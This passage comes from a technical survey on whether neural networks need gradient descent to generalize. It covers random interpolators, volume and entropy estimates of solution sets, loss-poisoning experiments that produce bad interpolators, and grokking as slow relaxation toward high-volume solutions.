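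The average accuracy over all random interpolators avoids the problem because it needs no normalisation. Peleg and Hein measured it for LeNets of different widths, from 269 parameters to the original 43,746, and for a fully connected network and a small ResNet. For each training set size, they collected 100 interpolators per method and averaged over four sets of images. Width made little difference to the accuracy of random interpolators, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fitted the data also stayed about the same. Networks trained with SGD, by contrast, clearly improved with width, and their decision boundaries moved further from the images.

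Even the narrowest network could fit any labelling of these small training sets. It could also represent good solutions, since it still reached zero training error and predicted much better when Peleg and Hein trained it on 400 images. But SGD did not find weights that good when training on the smaller sets. Peleg and Hein leave open whether another optimiser could find them, in which case very wide networks would be less necessary.

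### Why width can make random fits useless

In a simpler model, greater width makes random interpolators predict worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studied matrix factorisation, where the true matrix again has low rank and there are fewer linear measurements (weighted sums of its entries) than entries. The width is the size of the inner matrices, and the depth is the number of factors.

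In a product with width 1, every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, so known entries can determine an unknown one. If the top row of a 2×2 matrix is (2, 4) and the bottom row starts with 3, the last entry must be 3 × 4/2 = 6. Any width-1 product that fits the three known entries perfectly therefore predicts the fourth correctly.

With width k, each entry is a sum of k such products. Two entries in the same row are

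W₁₁ = (a₁b₁ + … + a_k b_k)/√k and W₁₂ = (a₁c₁ + … + a_k c_k)/√k.

The two entries share the values a₁ to a_k. If we draw all the a's, b's and c's from a standard normal distribution, the entries are uncorrelated at every width k but still dependent, because large a's tend to make both entries large in absolute value. The correlation between their squares measures this dependence and is 1/(k + 3), which gives 25% for width 1, 12.5% for width 5 and 1% for width 97.

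As the width grows, the entries approach independent draws from a bell curve. In that limit, knowing some entries doesn't help predict the others. The same is true for general measurements. A matrix of independent bell-curve entries has no preferred direction, so its components at right angles to the training measurements are independent of those measurements. Alexander and colleagues define the test error on these components.

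Their theorem fixes the measurements and counts a network as a fit if its training loss is below a set threshold, since random real-valued weights never fit exactly. As the width goes to infinity, the probability that a random fit has a low test error approaches the same probability for a network drawn without looking at the data. For normally distributed weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. In the limit, a random fit is worse on average than answering zero for every unmeasured component, because it adds random error to the error from answering zero.

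The theorem requires independent weights from a distribution symmetric around zero, scaled down as the width increases. The factorisation may also apply an activation function between the factors, provided that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. Linear and tanh units meet this condition, but ReLU units don't.

Gradient descent avoids this failure because it tends to find products of low rank when the starting weights are small. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for products of two matrices with linear units, suitable measurements and very small starting weights. It guarantees that gradient descent reaches a small test error with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. They believe the two theorems together give the first proven case in which guess-and-check predicts worse than gradient descent.

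Another experiment compared random fits with gradient descent on 5×5 matrices of rank one, using 15 measurements and two factors. As the width increased, the test error of random fits rose until it matched that of untrained random draws. Gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh units, and somewhat less well with leaky ReLU, which passes on a fraction of any negative input and is not covered by the theorem.

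This result is compatible with Buzaglo and colleagues' bound for students with narrow teachers, because their bound requires more examples as the student gets wider, whereas here the number of measurements stays fixed. The threshold for the training loss also stays fixed, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a stricter threshold at each width would produce better fits, though Alexander and colleagues exclude this in a more restricted case.

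Peleg and Hein's random interpolators, by contrast, stayed about equally accurate as their networks widened. The form of the inputs may explain the difference. Each column of a factorised matrix is the output of a network whose input is a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these inputs share no nonzero entries, so a very wide random network gives them unrelated outputs. But two photographs of a seven share many bright pixels, so their outputs stay correlated even in a very wide random network, and fitting one affects the prediction for the other. If so, the accuracy of random interpolators should level off with width instead of falling to chance, roughly as Peleg and Hein observed.

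### Two opposite results about depth

Alexander and colleagues also proved that depth can improve the predictions of random fits. In a product of many random matrices, the largest singular value tends to outgrow the others, because each factor stretches some directions more than others and the differences compound. After enough factors, the product is close to a matrix of rank one.

The speed depends on the width. A standard formula for random products implies that, for 2×2 matrices with independent, normally distributed entries, each additional factor eventually halves the ratio of the second singular value to the first. Halving it takes about five factors for 5×5 matrices and about 137 for 100×100 matrices, so the depth has to be large relative to the width for the ratio to become small.

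Now suppose that the true matrix W* has rank one, and that a random product W also has rank one and nearly fits the measurements. The difference W − W* has a rank of at most two. Alexander and colleagues assume that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every matrix of rank two or less, a condition called the restricted isometry property. It guarantees that

(1 − δ)·‖W − W*‖² ≤ the sum of the squared training errors,

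where δ is a number below 1 that describes the quality of the measurements. With δ = 0.5, the squared distance from the truth is at most twice the sum of the squared training errors, so a random product that fits the data well must be close to the true matrix.

A product of finitely many matrices is only approximately of rank one, so the proof has to show that departures from rank one rarely matter. For a fixed width, the probability that a random fit has a test error above a constant multiple of the training threshold falls as 1/d, where d is the depth. The constant depends only on δ. In experiments with width 5 and up to ten factors, random fits improved with depth and approached the accuracy of gradient descent.

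These assumptions are stronger than those for width. All units must be linear, and the true matrix must have rank one and norm one. The prior also rescales the weights so that the product has norm one, which the theorem about width does not allow. Both theorems contain unspecified constants, so neither implies anything about a factorisation of moderate size.

Depth had the opposite effect in Peleg and Hein's image classifiers. They started from a LeNet with two convolutional and three fully connected layers and repeatedly removed the largest layer until one of each kind remained. On MNIST, this reduced the number of parameters from 4,753 to 198. Random interpolators always predicted worse in the deeper networks. With SGD, the deeper networks predicted about as well as the shallower ones on zeros and sevens, but worse on threes and fives and on the CIFAR-10 images.

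Since depth affected both methods similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the network's design. They also found that deeper networks were less likely to fit the data when sampled at random, which they take as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions. This could also happen because more of the deep networks gave every image the same label, so the measurement doesn't establish the cause.

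Peleg and Hein say they are not claiming that depth is harmful in general. With enough data, deep networks often predict very well, and they suspect that the same would be true of random interpolators. Alexander and colleagues suggest that other differences between the networks may have confounded the result, because removing a layer also changes the number of parameters and the features that reach the last layer.

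The two findings can both be right, because they concern different targets. A deep linear product is strongly biased towards rank one, and the theorem assumes that the target has rank one. If the target had rank two, the same bias would make good fits rare. A deep convolutional network's inductive bias may not suit distinguishing birds from ships as well, particularly with so few examples to correct it.

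### Sixteen images and beyond

The accuracies of 83.6%, 82.8% and 96.3% all come from one set of 16 images. Collecting 2,000 networks per method averages out the variation between individual networks, but not the effect of using these particular zeros and sevens. Repeating the experiment with other classes and sample sizes makes the direction of the effect reliable, but the size of the gap could differ considerably on another set of images.

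There is also reason to expect an unusually large gap with so few examples, because in linear classifiers the choice among perfect fits matters most when data are scarce. Peleg and Hein did repeat their comparisons of width and depth with 128 images, with the same outcome, but they used zeros and sevens, their easiest pair of classes. Coin flips would match all 128 labels about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, so the experiment was feasible only because random networks fit these labels far more often than that.

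Random guessing can also work in much larger models that have already been trained. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many small random changes to the weights of a large pretrained model improve it on a given task, so picking the best of the changed models and combining their answers by vote can compete with standard methods of further training. In small models, such improvements are too rare to find this way. The result for large models doesn't show that guess-and-check works without training, because the guesses start from weights that gradient descent has already found.

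Testing the volume hypothesis on more data therefore requires estimating volume without guessing weights at random until a network fits the data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used such a method and found that, at least in networks with two-valued weights, the advantage of gradient training over random choice generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images.

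## What happens with more data than blind sampling can handle?

Blind sampling takes too long with more data, so researchers study random interpolators indirectly. One method replaces random networks with a mathematical approximation that is easy to sample. Others move through the parameter space in small steps and estimate how much volume each kind of network fills. These methods can handle hundreds or thousands of training examples, but their results conflict on whether randomly chosen or gradient-trained networks predict better.

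### How often does training find each function?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) asked whether SGD finds each function about as often as random choice would. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times from fresh random weights, stopped each run after the first pass with zero training error, and recorded how the network labelled 100 test images.

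They counted two networks as the same function if both gave those 100 images the same labels. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, such functions, and only about one in 7.6 × 10²⁴ of them gets at least 97 images right.

The share of runs that ended at a function estimates SGD's probability of finding it. To estimate the probability under random choice, Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process. If we draw a network's weights at random, its outputs on a set of images are random too. As layers get wider, the joint distribution of these outputs approaches a multidimensional bell curve, with correlations that depend on the images and the network's design. Once we fix the training outputs, standard formulas give the distribution of the test outputs.

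Suppose the outputs on one training image and one test image each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the training output must be 1, the test output has mean 0.9 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so it is positive with probability 98%. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 72%. The same calculation works for 10,000 training images and 100 test images. We can sample a million labellings this way without using any networks.

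The two samples were very similar. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each sample. For these functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰.

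Other tasks gave similar results. On Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional network and its Gaussian process both produced the same labelling more than 99% of the time. On an ionosphere dataset with 301 training examples, Adam had an error of 4.59% and the Gaussian process 5.41%. For a network trained on 45,000 film reviews to classify them, the errors were 5.22% with Adadelta, another variant of SGD, and 5.04% with the Gaussian process.

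### Why training might follow volume

SGD follows the slope of the loss from one starting point, so it isn't obvious why its results should resemble random draws. Mingard and colleagues suggest that a function with a large volume can usually be reached from many starting points. If volumes differ by a factor of 10²⁰, a hundredfold bias in the optimiser towards some functions will barely change which ones are common.

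If this explanation is right, agreement should be worse when the volumes are less uneven. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels. SGD's error on 50 test images was 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. SGD found the high-volume functions but also many others, which were less accurate.

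The amount of data matters too. With a squared loss and the optimiser Adagrad, the test errors were as follows:

| Training images | Adagrad | Gaussian process | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.68% | 5.29% | 1.97 |
| 5,000 | 1.24% | 1.98% | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.14% | 1.61% | 1.41 |

With 1,000 images, training halved the error, and the functions found by the Gaussian process accounted for only about 40% of Adagrad's runs. With more data, the two methods' errors became closer in both absolute and relative terms.

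### What a factor of ten can hide

Agreement to within a factor of ten is impressive on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it still allows practically important differences in accuracy. With cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, the test error was 1.02% with RMSprop, 1.23% with Adadelta, 2.20% with Adam and 2.63% with Adagrad. The estimate for random choice is the same for all four. Reducing Adam's batch size to 32 lowered its error to 1.13%, and increasing it to 512 raised the error to 2.67%.

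Mingard and colleagues argue that volume explains why overparameterised networks predict well at all, while the choice of optimiser matters for improving networks that already do. Their data support this distinction, since an error of 1% or 3% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. But the small-sample dispute concerned a difference of more than 13 percentage points, which is hard to dismiss as fine-tuning.

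The Gaussian process used to estimate random choice describes infinitely wide networks, and Pakman and colleagues object that it does not directly apply to finite, practical ones. Mingard and colleagues chose fairly wide layers for this reason, and cite earlier evidence that the approximation is accurate for such networks.

A bigger concern is that very wide networks may be a special case in which training resembles random choice. In linear regression, gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights is exactly equivalent to drawing an interpolator at random, and very wide networks trained with very small steps behave almost like linear models. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from this limit, known as the neural tangent kernel. The sampled functions included those found by only 65.8% of the SGD runs, so the limit doesn't fully describe how their networks trained. Still, agreement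 at a width of 1,024 is weak evidence about much narrower networks.

The squared-loss estimate also requires more than zero training error. Outputs must be close to +1 or −1, while guess-and-check requires only the right sign. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the probability of a positive test output is 98% when the training output must be close to +1, but 86% when it only has to be positive. The estimate may therefore describe fits with larger margins than those of typical random interpolators.

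For cross-entropy, Mingard and colleagues used a version that requires only the correct sign, but it needs a further approximation that tends to underestimate the probabilities. To correct for this, they multiplied all the probabilities for a task by the same constant. The constant was 3.59 for the main MNIST network but 115,000 for the film-review network, so the absolute probabilities for the film-review network are not very informative.

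The method works only with small test sets. If a labelling of 100 images has a probability of 10%, a similar labelling of 200 images has a probability of about 1%, and one of 1,000 images about 10⁻¹⁰. With so few images, the results depend on which ones are chosen. Switching to another set of 100 changed Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.62%.

### Measuring volume with a random walk

Another approach groups networks by how well they perform instead of by the function they compute. It measures the entropy S(L, A), the logarithm of the volume of parameter settings with training loss L and test accuracy A.

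Suppose that networks at some low training loss have a test accuracy of either 70%, with an entropy of −50, or 90%, with an entropy of −47. The 90% networks then fill e³, or about 20, times as much volume as the 70% networks, so networks picked at random at this loss average 89% accuracy. Physicists call this average the equilibrium value, because a system thoroughly mixed by random motion spends time in each group of states in proportion to the group's volume.

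The difficulty is measuring volumes that are unimaginably small. A random walk through the parameter space would almost never come across a perfect fit to hundreds of images. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, solves this by making common groups harder to enter. If g(i) is the current estimate of group i's volume, the walk accepts a proposed step from group i to group j with probability

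min(1, g(i)/g(j)).

For example, suppose a model has 1,000 parameter settings, of which 10 predict well and 990 predict badly, and each step of the walk proposes one of the 1,000 at random. From a bad setting, the walk proposes a good one 1% of the time and always accepts it. From a good setting, it proposes a bad one 99% of the time but accepts it with probability 10/990, so it moves from good to bad on 1% of steps too. The walk therefore spends half its time among the 10 good settings, whereas an ordinary random walk would spend 1% of its time there.

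This requires knowing the volumes we want to measure, so the algorithm starts by assuming they are equal. After every step, it multiplies the estimate for the current group by a factor f, so groups that the walk visits too often become harder to enter. Once the visits are spread almost evenly, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and repeats the process with smaller corrections. When f is very close to 1, the estimates give the groups' relative volumes.

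Using test accuracy to define the groups doesn't train the networks on the test data. The walk is designed to oversample rare groups, and the estimates of g correct for this. Mele and colleagues used the same algorithm in an earlier density-of-states study, but they measured only training error, so their results couldn't show how well the perfect fits predict.

### Random choice ahead of training

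Ge Zhang applied the Wang–Landau algorithm to the two-armed spiral with 40 training points. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units, and the random walk for each pair of training and test sets took 32 billion steps. For comparison, Zhang trained 100 networks of each design with Adam, using all the training points in every step.

At the same training loss, the equilibrium networks were always more accurate than the trained ones. With four layers of eight units, the trained networks averaged 78% on the test points after 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 87% at equilibrium. Across all the designs, the advantage was between 9 and 12 percentage points. The gap was smaller after longer training. After 2,000 passes, the accuracies for the four-layer design were 74% and 86%, so training beyond 5,000 passes might have narrowed the gap further.

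Zhang also measured entropy for all networks that classified every training point correctly, whatever their loss. Among these, deeper networks tended to predict better and wider ones worse. Zhang found the effect of width counterintuitive and had no explanation for it. The effect may depend on the constraint, because when loss was fixed at about 0.08, networks with three layers of six units and networks with three layers of eight units both had an equilibrium accuracy of 85%.

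Ge Zhang also co-wrote a larger, later study, *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025; published in a journal in 2026). In it, Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured entropy for networks with up to a million parameters on four machine learning tasks, including classification and regression.

To explore such large parameter spaces, they combined the Wang–Landau approach with molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating how atoms move. Their method treats each parameter as a particle's position and the loss as energy. The slope of the loss then helps to choose useful moves, whereas Zhang's earlier walk had to try random ones. The method uses gradients to reach rare regions and then corrects for how often it went there, so it still estimates volume rather than simply heading to the nearest solution.

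Yang and colleagues found that equilibrium networks generally predicted better than conventionally trained ones, a difference they call the high-entropy advantage. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared when the networks were wide enough. That fits reasonably well with the close agreement between SGD and random sampling that Mingard and colleagues found at a width of 1,024. Networks used in practice are often wide, so the result for narrow networks does not imply that replacing SGD with random sampling would improve predictions in practice.

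### Networks with two-valued weights

Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm without gradients to see how the comparison changes with the amount of data. Every weight in their networks was +1 or −1, so the total volume is the number of possible settings of the weights. The base model had one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, with 75,958 weights. A deeper model had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many units in its hidden fully connected layer. They trained the networks on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST to classify images into ten categories.

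The random walk flipped a few weights at a time, typically three to nine, and stayed among networks with at most five training errors. Several walks covered overlapping ranges of test accuracy and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

Among the networks with no training errors, the estimated volume peaked sharply at one test accuracy. A network chosen at random from this group will therefore almost certainly have an accuracy close to the peak. The peak became narrower with more training images.

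For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which stores a real number for each weight, updates it using gradients, and uses only its sign to compute the network's output. They used Adam, both with all the images in each step and with small batches. The table shows the base model's test accuracy with full-batch training, the difference in accuracy, and the random networks' error divided by the trained networks' error.

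| Training images | Random | Trained | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.73 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 1.99 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.39 |

The gap shrinks on both datasets, but this is weak evidence that the two methods are becoming equivalent. If one method always makes twice as many errors as the other, the gap still falls from 20 points to 2 when more data reduces their error rates from 40% and 20% to 4% and 2%. Linear classifiers behave much like this when data are plentiful, since the choice among perfect fits then changes the error by a constant factor.

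On MNIST, the base model's error ratio rises from 71.5/41.3 = 1.73 with 30 images to 25.0/11.5 = 2.17 with 600. With more data, gradient training thus removes a larger share of the random networks' errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls, so the methods become more alike by either measure.

The full set of results, which covers 12 comparisons across two datasets, three models and two batch settings, has the same split. The gap is smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all 12 comparisons. The error ratio is also lower with 600 images in all six Fashion-MNIST comparisons, but it is higher in five of the six MNIST comparisons. The exception is the base model with small batches.

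The gap also does not always shrink steadily with more data. For the deeper model on MNIST with full-batch training, it falls from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rises to 12.6. With small batches, the gap is larger at 600 images than at 300 for the deeper model on MNIST and for the base and deeper models on Fashion-MNIST, but by at most 1.1 points. The accuracy of trained networks often varied by several points between runs, so these increases could easily be noise.

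### Does the amount of data settle the dispute?

Pakman and colleagues argue that their results reconcile the earlier studies. Peleg and Hein compared random and trained networks mostly on 32 images or fewer and found a clear advantage for SGD. Yang and colleagues found that random choice does as well or better, in experiments that Pakman and colleagues place in the high-sample regime. Both findings could be right if the advantage of gradient training shrinks as data are added.

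The first part of this argument has good support. The gap shrank in every comparison between 30 and 600 images, and Mingard and colleagues found the same trend with ordinary continuous weights and up to 10,000 images.

But the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. Random networks already predicted better than trained ones on Zhang's spiral, which had just 40 training points. They did not predict better in any of Pakman and colleagues' own comparisons, even with 600 images.

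The results probably also differ because the studies held different things fixed. Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, considered all networks with zero training error. Zhang compared random and trained networks at the same low training loss, and Yang and colleagues also measured entropy at a given training loss. When the weights can't grow freely, as in Zhang's experiment, a low loss requires large margins, so the comparison leaves out most random interpolators, whose margins are small. This can hide any advantage SGD gains from larger margins, as in the first guess-and-check study.

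The networks and training methods also differed. Random choice can look good when compared with a trained network that performs poorly, and Zhang's networks were still improving when training stopped. This doubt applies less to the study by Yang and colleagues, because Pakman and colleagues describe its SGD as highly optimised.

Two-valued weights could have the opposite effect. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) also describes how algorithms for the binary perceptron reach rare, dense clusters of solutions, even though nearly all solutions are isolated. If the same is true of Pakman and colleagues' networks, training with BinaryConnect may find solutions that random choice almost never would, and the gap might be smaller in a similar network with continuous weights. The difference between two-valued and continuous weights could be one of degree, since the same paper cites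 evidence that shallow networks with continuous weights also have rare, wide minima among far more numerous narrow ones.

The studies also disagree about width. Pakman and colleagues found that their wider random networks predicted better in five of six cases and equally well, to within 0.1 points, in the sixth. Peleg and Hein saw little effect, and Zhang saw a negative one. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and datasets. This explanation is reasonable, but it could also account for part of the disagreement that they attribute to the amount of data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the amount of data in one continuous-weight network and compare random and trained solutions both at equal loss and over the whole solution set.

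## When does training end at a perfect fit that fails on new data?

Random choice and ordinary training both tend to find interpolators that do much better than chance on new data. However, researchers can lead training to bad interpolators by changing the loss or the starting weights. On some tasks, ordinary training also reaches a bad interpolator first and takes a long time to leave it.

### Training a network to fail

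Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced bad interpolators by "poisoning" the training loss. They took a second set of images, the poison images, from the same source as the training set and added a loss term that is small when the network misclassifies them. A large enough network can fit every training image while misclassifying the poison images. It then also fails on test images that played no part in training.

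Huang and colleagues' main example was a set of house-number photographs, which comes with 531,000 extra images that can serve as poison. Ordinary training reached 97.1% test accuracy and poisoned training 28.2%, though both networks started from the same weights and classified all the training images correctly. On a small two-dimensional dataset, they also switched to the poisoned loss at many points along the path of ordinary SGD and found a bad interpolator close to every one, so distance doesn't explain why SGD avoids them.

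Huang and colleagues explain it by volume. They estimated the size of the low-loss region around each solution from its extent in 3,000 random directions, as Fan and colleagues later did with 500. For the house numbers, the region around a good solution had at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the region around a bad one. In a network with 269,722 parameters, the size of the one they trained on CIFAR-10, a difference of only 9% in average radius is enough to produce that ratio.

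The comparison has a weakness, because a poisoned network has to fit the wrong labels of the poison images as well as the training set, and fitting more examples tends to shrink the region around a solution whether or not the labels are right. Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on larger sets of correctly labelled data had smaller regions around them and predicted better. A small region can therefore mean that a network has fitted a lot of additional information, whether useful or not.

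### Starting from random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, changed only the starting weights, not the loss. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy, and trained a network to fit random labels on the copies. Starting from the resulting weights, they then trained the same network on the original images with the correct labels. The table shows the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

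| Training on the correct labels | Ordinary start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With an L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and an L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Data augmentation here means randomly cropping and flipping the images. With plain SGD, the bad start lowered test accuracy by almost 29 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 40 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Any one of the three additions recovered most of the lost accuracy, and all three together recovered all of it.

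Plain SGD seems to have made only the changes needed to fit the correct labels. From the bad start, it moved the weights by 0.21 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 times from an ordinary start. If SGD drew interpolators at random from the whole solution set, the starting point would not matter. Any claim that SGD behaves like random choice must therefore assume the usual random starting weights.

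Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation plays a far more important role than researchers had recognised. Their results make this less clear, because momentum closed the gap almost entirely and is not a penalty. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. With the fraction they used, 0.9, steps in a steady direction become up to ten times as large, so the benefit may come partly from larger steps. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of their paper, *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020), also asked for a weaker claim, that explicit regularisation "can be" stronger than implicit bias. Damian and colleagues showed that noise can also help a network leave a bad solution, by adding label noise while training a network that had first learned random labels.

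### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, improved the method of measuring distances in random directions. They define the region around a network by its behaviour instead of its loss. A parameter setting belongs to the region if the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between its predicted probabilities and the original network's is below 0.01, and stays below 0.01 at every point on the straight line between them.

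If r is the distance to the edge in a random direction and n is the number of parameters, the region's volume is

volume = (volume of a ball of radius 1) × (average of rⁿ).

The average is correct in principle but practically impossible to estimate from ordinary random directions, because a few extremely rare directions dominate it. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid with radius 1 along half its axes and 10 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.16, but nearly every random direction points partly along the short axes and reaches the edge at about 1.41. An estimate from these directions is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵².

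Scherlis and Belrose therefore bias their choice of directions towards the flatter axes and correct the formula for that bias. The running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores show roughly which axes are flat. They also measure a region by its probability under the distribution of initial weights instead of its volume, because some regions have infinite volume. For example, a weight attached to a pixel that is always blank can take any value without affecting the output.

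The result is still effectively a lower bound. A simple inequality shows that the chance of overestimating the volume by m or more orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ, but the method can easily underestimate it by millions of orders of magnitude. A larger estimate is therefore almost certainly more accurate.

They applied the method to a network with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without poisoning. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when they measured behaviour only on the clean training images, which both networks classified correctly. For much of the training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps, around when the losses on the validation images and the poison images diverged strongly. Volume also tended to fall as the networks learned more, so comparing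 volumes is informative only between networks that have learned the training data about equally well.

Scherlis and Belrose also show what else a test of the volume hypothesis has to measure. Let A be a set of good low-loss settings and B a set of bad ones. Then

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = ln(V(A)/V(B)) + ln(D(A)/D(B)),

where P is the probability that training ends in a set, V is the set's volume under the distribution of initial weights, and D is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density there. If training treated all settings with equal loss alike, the last term would be zero. Scherlis and Belrose consider this unlikely for real networks and favour the weaker claim that the volume term is the larger of the two. Their experiments concern only volume, and only around individual networks, so they can't show how large the other term is.

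### Memorising first and generalising later

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and predicting new data well. The standard example is addition modulo a prime number, where sums wrap around as on a clock. In the original 2022 experiments, a network needed about a thousand steps to fit the training examples and about a million to predict the others. For most of that time, the training error did not show that the network was still changing.

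Weight decay is a natural explanation. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that gradient flow with very weak weight decay has two phases. It first finds the solution it would reach without weight decay. Then, over a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, it drifts along the set of solutions towards smaller weights.

We can see both phases in the earlier regression problem, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 with w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². Suppose the true weights are (0, 2.5). If u₁ and u₂ both start at 1, gradient flow removes 99% of the training error within a quarter of a time unit. The weights settle near (1.35, 1.82), which predicts badly on new inputs, and they stay there without weight decay. Adding weight decay, as a penalty of (λ/2)(u₁² + u₂²), slowly shrinks w₁ while w₂ grows to keep the fit almost perfect. Reducing w₁ from 1.35 to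 a tenth of that takes about 2.4/λ time units, or 2,400 for λ = 0.001, and lowers the expected squared error on new inputs a hundredfold.

Smaller weights predict better here only because the true weights happen to have the smallest norm. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggest why this may also be true in modular addition. They describe the network as a mixture of two circuits, or internal mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. The network quickly learns a circuit that memorises the examples, and slowly learns one that carries out the general rule. A circuit is efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights.

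Suppose the memorising circuit gives 1 unit of output per unit of norm, the general circuit gives 2, and the network must produce a total output of 10 on the training examples. Memorising alone takes a squared norm of 100. The combination with the smallest squared norm, 20, gets 8 units of output from the general circuit and 2 from the memorising one. On a new input, the general circuit's right answer therefore outweighs the memorising circuit's wrong one. In deeper networks, where output grows at least as fast as the square of the norm, the solution with the smallest norm uses only the more efficient circuit.

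Adding examples to the training set doesn't make the general circuit less efficient, because it already handles them, but the memorising circuit needs larger weights for each one. With few enough examples, the memorising circuit should therefore be more efficient than the general one. If it gave 4 units of output per unit of norm in our example, it would supply 8 of the 10 units, and the network would be wrong on new inputs.

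Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, but networks that used the general rule did not. The researchers then took networks that had learned the rule from all the pairs and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, test accuracy collapsed, which they call ungrokking. As the theory predicts, the critical size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because stronger decay reduces the total output without changing which circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same output.

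The theory also allows the two circuits to be evenly matched. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%. Others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of passes before generalising fully. The circuits' efficiency varied widely with the random seed, which sets the initial weights, and the most efficient memorising circuits were more efficient than some of the general ones. Whether a network generalises can therefore depend on chance when the number of examples is near the critical size.

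### Grokking as a slow approach to random choice

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, explain the delay by entropy. Rapid cooling can turn a liquid into glass, whose atoms are stuck in a disordered arrangement that changes extremely slowly. By analogy, training lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a memorising state. It then drifts slowly towards equilibrium, the kind of state that fills the most volume at that loss.

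The same four researchers had earlier found that equilibrium networks often predict better than trained ones. Here they applied the same density-of-states method to one-layer transformers on three rules modulo 67, using half of all input pairs as training data. For x + y and x² + y, training with AdamW produced grokking. At low training loss, the equilibrium networks predicted far better than the networks trained with AdamW did during the memorising phase.

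The volume also showed no dip between memorising and generalising networks. Physicists call such a dip an entropy barrier. If networks with intermediate test accuracy had filled much less volume than those at either end, a randomly moving network would rarely have crossed between those ends. The lack of a dip suggests that the delay comes from slow movement rather than a barrier.

However, equilibrium does not guarantee good prediction. Both the trained networks and the equilibrium networks failed on the third rule, x³ + xy² + y. Some networks reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing. Random choice therefore fails on this rule with the same architecture that makes it succeed on simpler ones.

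Fan and colleagues had suggested that the regions around networks that have grokked, though individually small, might be numerous enough to have a large total volume. The total volumes that Zhang, Shang and colleagues estimated are consistent with this.

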